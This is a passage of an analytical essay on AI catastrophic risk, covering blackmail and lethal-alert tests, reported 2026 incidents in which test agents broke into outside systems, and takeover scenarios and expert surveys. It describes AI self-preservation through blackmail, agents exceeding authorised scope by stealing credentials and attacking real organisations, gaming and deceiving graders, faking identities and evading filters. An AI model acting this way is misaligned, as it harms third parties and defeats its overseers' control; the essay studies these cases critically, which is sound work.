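An attacker who controls a computer does not always control the machines that rely on it. One of Thierry's examples is an AI that shuts down air traffic control worldwide or crashes every plane in the air, killing several million people. Shutting down the controllers' computers does not bring planes down, because controllers talk to pilots and the pilots fly the planes. When Britain's flight-planning system failed in August 2023, the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers but injured none of them. To crash the planes, an attacker would have to break into the aircraft's own computers or mislead a large number of pilots, who have their own instruments and collision warnings.

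Whether software needs people's willing help to cause physical harm depends mostly on how long the harm has to go on. A command that opens a valve or stops a ventilator needs nobody's help if the equipment is connected and no safeguard blocks it. Harm that requires months of physical work still depends on people, who repair power lines, load chemicals, replace failed computer parts and deliver fuel. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of these stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements. Until robots can do this work, an AI system that cut off a region's electricity would also shut down any data centre it was running on there once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

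## Whether real AI systems have taken harmful actions nobody asked for

A program that can break into a network is much more dangerous if it would do so without being told to. Researchers first found this behaviour in staged tests. Then, in 2026, AI agents under test attacked the computers of real organisations. The agent's instructions matter in each case, because an attack made on request shows only that somebody could misuse the agent.

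### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from several developers. The researchers put each model in charge of email at an invented company and gave it a harmless business goal. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to protect itself or to threaten anyone, but many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Fortune (2025) and Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* report these rates:

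| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 12% |

Fortune wrote that all the leading models behaved similarly, but Llama 4 clearly did not.

In another scene, the executive was stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, which had set off an emergency alert. The model could cancel alerts, a power intended for drills. According to VentureBeat, most of the models cancelled this one, which left him to die and prevented their own replacement. Anthropic called the scene "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to set up a current model that way.

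The legal scholar Peter Salib took the study as a sign that "rogue AI" was no longer only science fiction. The title of his article, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), implies that the models were trying to survive, but the scenario can't establish that. A model could also cancel the alert because it couldn't pursue its goal after being replaced, just as the coffee robot disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee.

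### Whether the models were playing a part

Critics object that the scene reads like a short story in which the affair appears only to provide material for blackmail. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so blackmail may just be the most likely way for such a story to continue.

A group at AISI, the British institute that built the simulated networks, made a broader criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. For example, the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky seemed to form sentences in sign language until Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, studied the films and concluded that Nim was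 mostly copying his teachers.

The blackmail study was stronger evidence than an anecdote because the researchers ran the same scene many times on many models. But the scene gave the model a secret it could use for blackmail and few other ways to prevent its replacement. The 96 per cent rate applies only to that scene, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

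Anthropic's researchers acknowledged these limits when they published the study, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also offered some evidence against the objection that the model was only role-playing. In one version of the experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been role-playing because it recognised a test, we would expect more blackmail in the second group. This isn't conclusive, because a model can also write that a scene is real as part of playing a role.

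Anthropic has since accepted a version of the critics' explanation. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as saying that the behaviour originally came from "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The behaviour can still do harm even if this explanation is right, because a model that continues a story about an evil machine while connected to a working email account still sends the email. Gavalas's conversations with Gemini also read like fiction, but he drove to a real storage centre.

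### Repeats with newer models

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which it released in October 2025, has blackmailed anybody in the test. Anthropic found that one small set of training examples was enough to reduce the blackmail rate to zero. In these examples, Claude advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and acts by using tools. This difference is encouraging because it means the improvement can't come just from memorising the right answers to similar scenes.

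Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved on the test after training on invented scenes similar to it. But Anthropic reports that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Some of the good results may also come from models recognising the test. In its safety assessment of Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results for scenes involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency. The effect could be large. If Claude Opus 4 had written in every run that it was being tested, and had otherwise behaved the same, its rate in that version would have been 6.5 per cent, low enough to look fairly safe.

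*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies are good evidence that such failures can happen, but not of how often they do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

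In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that each agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness and told that it would fail if it used any other approach. But many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot produce the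 flag in 30 to 40 per cent of them.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for other agents. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used login details exposed on the internet, ran commands on 41 of the worker machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private collections of code.

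Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not just submit the flags because, in their reasoning, they assumed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to find out how this grader worked so that they could deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

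Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. Neither figure is the probability that an ordinary agent would attack a company, because the agents on the board had mostly gone looking for a way to cheat, and many of the others may never have found the board.

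The models were also unusual. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its normal safeguards switched off.

### What the agents wrote and did

The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

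| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model assigned each agent a single main reason, which was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Fortune (2026) had earlier described the agents as looking for answers to the test, which seems to fit only the smaller group.

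These counts are rough. The investigators did not have time to check them carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the sorting, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The agents' reasoning also contains a lot of emotional language, such as "OH MY GOD!" when one of them found the message board. The ape researchers' mistake would be easiest to repeat here, because a model trained on human writing can produce such phrases whether or not it feels anything.

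Some agents wrote that they were going beyond their limits, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. In all of the roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

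Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain the attack. The agents resembled Armstrong's hypothetical spam filter, which can understand a limit without having any reason to obey it. They did worse than the filter in one respect, because their limit was written in their instructions, while the filter's was unspoken.

Unlike the coffee robot, many of the agents volunteered for experiments that helped the others but could end their own run or make them fail their own task. One ran an experiment after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried something that could cause a fatal crash, and its record stops immediately afterwards.

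This fits the theory of instrumental goals if the agents were pursuing the group's success. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing its own task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, the group would gain three passes from the experiment and lose 0.02 of one. Staying switched on is useful only when it serves the goal, and here it often did not. The agents may also have acted this way simply because OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

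### The 122 runs

Later that month, agents being tested by AISI went after real people. AISI was comparing two simulated networks and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that nobody had approved. The report's figures give these rates:

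| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The rate for Mythos 5 is less precise than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

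That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project maintained by volunteers. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

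The agent's instructions were to solve the challenge. They did not tell it to deceive anybody, but they did not forbid deception either, because AISI had not thought a ban necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

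It is unclear whether the agent's behaviour depended on the people being real. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that they were. If the agent treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise, its actions would be less alarming as evidence about its goals, but they would still endanger the maintainer and anyone who later installed the code.

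AISI was not the only tester to find such behavior. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers found cases in July in which OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully.

Anthropic had recently reported incidents too. AISI considered these along with OpenAI's incidents and its own, and concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority during internal work, as well as from people who misuse public models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI found, so the company's progress against blackmail had evidently not made its models safe in general.

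### Over-eager work or instrumental goals

Many people interpret these incidents as agents pursuing their assigned tasks too eagerly. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirits who grant wishes in ways the wisher did not intend. On this reading, it is unsurprising that the agents attacked the wrong things, because testers had told them to attack things, switched off their safeguards and given some of them impossible tasks.

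Others see this behavior as an example of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents collected login details and took over computers because these helped them get a better score. Two thirds of the sampled attackers gave a general interest in shared equipment or login details as a reason, so some were gathering resources without a definite plan for using them.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, and an agent that steals a password to finish its assigned task is already pursuing an instrumental goal, even if it has no strange or secret final goal. The difference would show once the task was done or the stolen access turned out to be useless. An agent that was only over-eager to finish its task would have no reason to keep the access, whereas one that sought power more generally would keep it.

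The evidence favours the explanation that the agents were over-eager in their work. One coordinating agent was looking for a way to change the test through Hugging Face's computers. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. The investigators also found little reasoning about hiding from people. Agents made false entries in at least 96 of the records while learning to alter them, but these were small trials, and the purpose was to deceive the grader.

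Bad test design is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's instructions did state a limit, and AISI's agents misbehaved even in some runs where the task was possible. OpenAI also found an early case unrelated to a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet. It could not reach them, so it tried to break into an internal server to get internet access, but failed. This situation is much more ordinary than a server room without oxygen, since tasks at work often turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a password has expired.

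OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The research model was trained while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet, so training may have rewarded some of the habits it later showed. If so, those habits came from training rather than from anyone's choice or a desire for power.

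The incidents count against the claim that AI has only the goals its designers set. Hundreds of agents met an obstacle and, instead of stopping or asking for help, looked for another way past it and found several, which MCAS did not do. They pass the practical test for having a goal, although that goal was close to the one they were given. The incidents provide no good evidence that an agent has adopted a final goal unrelated to its task or tried to disempower people.

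Nobody has published a rate for how often this happens in ordinary use. There is reason to expect a lower rate than in tests, because AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe.

### Whether the difference matters to a victim

Whether an agent was over-eager or seeking power makes almost no difference to a person it harms. If a patient died because an agent had locked a hospital's records, the agent's output would pass the but-for test either way. The difference matters for preventing further deaths. Clearer instructions, tasks that can be completed and narrower access should help a good deal with an over-eager agent. They would help less with an agent that kept looking for access after its work was finished, and that agent would also have a reason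 to hide what it was doing.

No public record links a death to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The chatbot cases come closest. Gemini allegedly encouraged Gavalas to die, although nobody wanted that outcome, but there is no evidence that his death was the model's goal. The executive in the server room was fictional, and the attacks of 2026 hit computers that store code and data, which nobody's life directly depended on. This record is only moderately reassuring, because agents able to carry out such attacks are very new, and a death caused by a missing hospital record could easily look like the result of an ordinary computer fault.

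## Whether it could be stopped, and how many people could die

Stopping a dangerous AI system depends on both the system and the people around it. "The Off-Switch Game" examines whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Switching off a computer takes seconds, but somebody also has to notice the harm, know where every copy of the system is running, have the authority to stop it, and accept losing the work it was doing. An agent that locks one hospital's records might kill a patient before anyone notices. To kill billions, a system would have to keep going for much longer while people tried to stop it.

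### What switching off requires

The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long it takes to notice an attack by AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

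OpenAI responded more quickly in September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and reported the incident within five days, but it was already looking for this kind of behaviour. The investigators of the July attack had also found little reasoning about hiding from people, so a system that did try to hide could take much longer to catch.

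Once OpenAI knew about the agents, it could find them easily because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer can't find copies of a model as easily once the weights have been published or stolen. Suppose 1,000 copies are running on other people's machines and searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all the copies is about 1 in 23,000. A few surviving copies may not matter much, though. The largest models need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide and limits what a hidden copy can do.

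The company that runs a model normally has authority over it, but governments have some too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June. This shows a government can act quickly against a particular model. But the order did not switch the models off for Americans, and it must have ended or allowed exceptions within weeks, because AISI, a British body, was testing Mythos 5 in July.

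Switching off an AI system can itself cause deaths. A hospital that suddenly shut down one it relied on could cause delays like the one that contributed to a patient's death after the Synnovis attack. Suppose a shutdown would kill two people, and leaving the system on would kill 1,000 if a suspected fault is real. The shutdown saves lives on average if the chance that the fault is real is more than 0.2 per cent. An administrator who would be held responsible for the two deaths might still want much stronger proof.

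### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

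OpenAI went further after the September incident. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that more safeguards were in place. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the paused work.

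These pauses are evidence for the checkpoints argument, that people would have several chances to intervene. No leading company joined the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, but in 2026 two leading companies stopped valuable work after their agents misbehaved, even though nobody had died.

But the companies chose what to stop and for how long, and most of what they stopped was training and testing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw a service that hospitals or banks depended on. Competition also makes a long pause expensive. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies overstate this difficulty and could simply stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý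 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Even if nobody switched a system off in time, killing every human being would be extremely difficult. RAND, an American research organisation that has long studied nuclear war, examined the problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this by looking for one. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet.

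They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The researchers thought that even the use of every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. The explosions could not reach everyone, and they judged that the smoke and fallout would be unlikely to finish the job.
- **Disease.** The researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens. Some groups would be isolated or would isolate themselves, however, so an AI system would have to find and kill the survivors by other means. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive.
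- **Deliberate changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would probably leave some habitable places. To remove all of them, a system would need a huge industrial effort, and people would have to fail to stop it.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the comparison by describing nuclear war and climate change as unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics as the bigger threat. RAND concluded that causing extinction by any of the three would be immensely difficult, but could not show that it was impossible.

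It also listed four things an AI system would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The Sociable reports the related finding that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, connected it to enough critical systems and gave it the power to make decisions.

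The maintenance condition seems the hardest to meet, because a system that killed the people its computers still depended on would destroy itself. The condition that extinction be the system's objective is less clearly necessary. A system could kill everyone as a side effect, as the dam-builder kills ants in Hawking's comparison, and it would not need to hunt for survivors if no habitable land remained.

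A war or pandemic that killed 99 per cent of people would not meet RAND's standard for extinction, because about 83 million people would survive. The analysis is therefore good evidence that extinction is harder to cause than many people assume, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill a billion people.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist who worked on the study calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". These concerns overlap, since AI might help cause a pandemic or a nuclear war.

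### A single decisive takeover

The best-known argument that everyone would die is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that current training methods cannot give a superintelligent system the goals its makers want, and that such a system would defeat humanity. In their illustrative story, an AI system secretly escapes its developers' control, acquires money and human helpers, and weakens humanity until machines can replace it.

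They do not predict those particular events, but Soares means the ending literally. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," he told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He considers this the most likely outcome.

In this account, people fail to notice the danger until the system has spread beyond their reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not do this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment predates the summer's attacks, which showed that agents could already get into other organisations' computers, but not that they could keep that access when people tried to remove them.

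Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is a fair objection to the book's conclusion, since nobody could survive testing it. But researchers can test several of the claims that lead to that conclusion, such as whether agents keep stolen access after finishing their tasks.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, raises a more specific objection in the same article, that a design for a virus is far from a working virus because the physical work has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a system could trick scientists into doing the work. His reply addresses how software could get physical work done, but not how many steps could go wrong.

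Probably the strongest objection is in a 2025 review of the book by Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk. The book's argument depends on AI going quickly from too weak to threaten us to too strong to stop, and Collier thinks the book does little to show that it would. If progress is gradual, people will encounter systems that try to escape and fail, and can learn from them. The events of 2026 support her to some extent, since weaker systems misbehaved where people could see it and developers responded. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a fix that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one, and that people would get only one attempt with the strong one. They are right that it may fail, but that possibility is not enough to support the title's claim that everyone dies.

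### A gradual handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause a disaster, the permanent loss of human influence, without any system plotting against people. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some power over institutions even where they cannot vote. If AI did most of the work, institutions could neglect people with little harm to themselves. Companies and countries that kept slower, more expensive people in charge would tend to lose to those that did not.

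David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI in war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He said that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

In this account, people might notice everything and know where every computer is, but still not switch AI off because they would lose more by doing so each year. A country whose farms, deliveries and hospitals all ran on AI could not turn it off without risking famine. Deaths could also come slowly, if institutions that no longer needed people gave the land and energy people rely on to other uses.

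The most serious objection is that people could tell obedient AI systems to protect their interests. Owners could ask their systems to warn them if they were losing control, and governments could tax the owners to support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedience would not be enough, because competition would still push each owner to hand over more control. That is plausible for companies, which often do things that none of their employees would choose. But it doesn't explain why the owners would let the process continue until it killed them. The objection is therefore strong against extinction, but weaker against an outcome in which a few people remain in control and everyone else depends on their goodwill.

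*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, combines the two accounts. In its scenario, an AI system secretly gains control of its developer and its developer's rivals, and gives them useful inventions until robots run the economy and the armed forces. Developers who become frightened and shut their systems down fall behind. The AI kills people only at the end, because it needs their labour until the economy is automated, which the essay calls "the hard part".

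A commenter on the essay replied that the story fails if people keep control of the robot factories, drones and laboratories. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar remedy. But people would have to keep that control even when giving it up was profitable.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Readers often ask for a concrete story and then find the danger more believable because they have heard one, which is a known error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. The second group gave estimates about three times as high, although every future that fits the second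 description also fits the first.

Adding details to a story can make it easier to imagine, because they explain why one event leads to the next, but each detail is also something that might not happen. Suppose a takeover story has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The whole story then has a 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent, chance of happening. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 1.6 per cent.

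The general claim that AI will kill everyone is at least as probable as any one story in which it does. If there were 15 such stories, at most one of which could come true, and each had a 1 per cent chance, the general claim would have a probability of at least 15 per cent. Refuting one story would lower that by only 1 percentage point, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares are not much troubled by criticism of theirs. But they would still have to show that the other 14 stories exist. An obstacle that would prevent all of them, such as machines' need for human maintenance, matters much more than a flaw in one.

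### What experts estimate

Most of the published probabilities come from surveys, and the questions differ enough to change what the answers mean:

| What the question asked about | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | Median 2% |
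| The same, if AI progress is rapid | The same experts | Median 10% |
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | The same experts | Median 62% |

The first two rows come from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In its general question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could say 10 per cent while expecting nearly everyone to survive under the control of machines. The published figures combine the two outcomes, so they do not give a probability of extinction alone.

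Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority gave very high figures, which made the mean much higher than the median.

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that across three versions of the question, 1,489 researchers gave a mean of 18.2 per cent, and 51 per cent of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median that far.

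AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10 per cent replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. At the extreme, if everyone who did not reply would have answered zero, the mean answer would fall to about 2 per cent. On the other hand, staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The respondents also answered before the attacks of 2026.

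Wording can greatly change such answers. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of all occupations being automatable only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Wording seems to affect the extinction question less, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of it produced similar answers, though this doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

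Individual researchers have given more alarming figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Irving's was about 50 per cent, with no date given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These researchers know the technology well, but journalists and campaigners quote them because of their concern, so their estimates are weak evidence of what most researchers think.

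Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10 per cent. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the surveys, so the agreement adds little independent evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question is better for judging how many people could die, because it counts only deaths. The institute's experts thought an AI disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage was more likely than not by 2050. They put the chance of one that killed over a tenth of humanity by then at 1 per cent if AI progress was slow and 5 per cent if it was rapid. They agreed that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead people to impose protective measures before a catastrophe could kill that many.

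## Which explanations newcomers find convincing

Whether the public would demand protective measures before a catastrophe depends partly on which explanations of the danger people find convincing. Researchers and campaigners have tested many explanations on newcomers. Most of the tests were small, and several of the people who ran them want the public to worry more about AI.

The results are easy to misread because the tests measured four different things: how compelling people found an argument, whether they changed their estimate of the danger, whether they would act on it, and whether they supported a policy. Someone might call an argument compelling because it is clearly written, without thinking extinction any more likely. A father might sign a petition about chatbots for children without having an opinion about extinction. A voter who thinks catastrophe very unlikely might still support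 a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents.

### Ten arguments and a dummy

AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, compiled ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes testing the arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds, with about 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

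| Argument | Main idea | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People with far more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic | Among the three that raised them most |
| Catastrophic tools | AI could help people invent extremely destructive technology | Among the three that raised them most |
| Speed | Events could move too fast for people to steer them | Among the three that raised them most |
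| Second species | People dominate other animals through intelligence, and AI could surpass them | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle |
| Inferiority | People could lose control because AI makes better decisions | Middle |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how these powerful systems work | Among the weakest |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition among many AI systems could lead somewhere harmful | Among the weakest |
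| Large impacts | Any change this big could go badly wrong | Among the weakest |
| Expert opinion | Many experts think the risk is substantial | Weakest |

The arguments that did best were about familiar human activities getting out of control, followed by those about dangerous new agents. But the effects were small. In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 15 even if the arguments had no effect.

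The ranking is less reliable still, because the 500 people were divided among eleven texts, with about 45 for each. The eleventh was a dummy, which AI Impacts introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. Perhaps they were rating whether the text sounded true or was pleasant to read, instead of whether it supported the conclusion. Either way, we can learn little about an argument from a high rating in this poll. For example, one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

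In a small first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 80 if people were equally likely to move either way. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This is good evidence that testing an argument without counterarguments exaggerates how persuasive it would be in an ordinary debate, where somebody usually objects.

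A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested why expert opinion may have done poorly. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, but participants' initial estimates had a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent. Someone who had just written 11 per cent could reasonably lower their estimate after seeing the experts' figure, so the result doesn't establish that people ignore experts.

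Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot study in which expert opinion did better. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophe and their support for federal regulation. He scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more":

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
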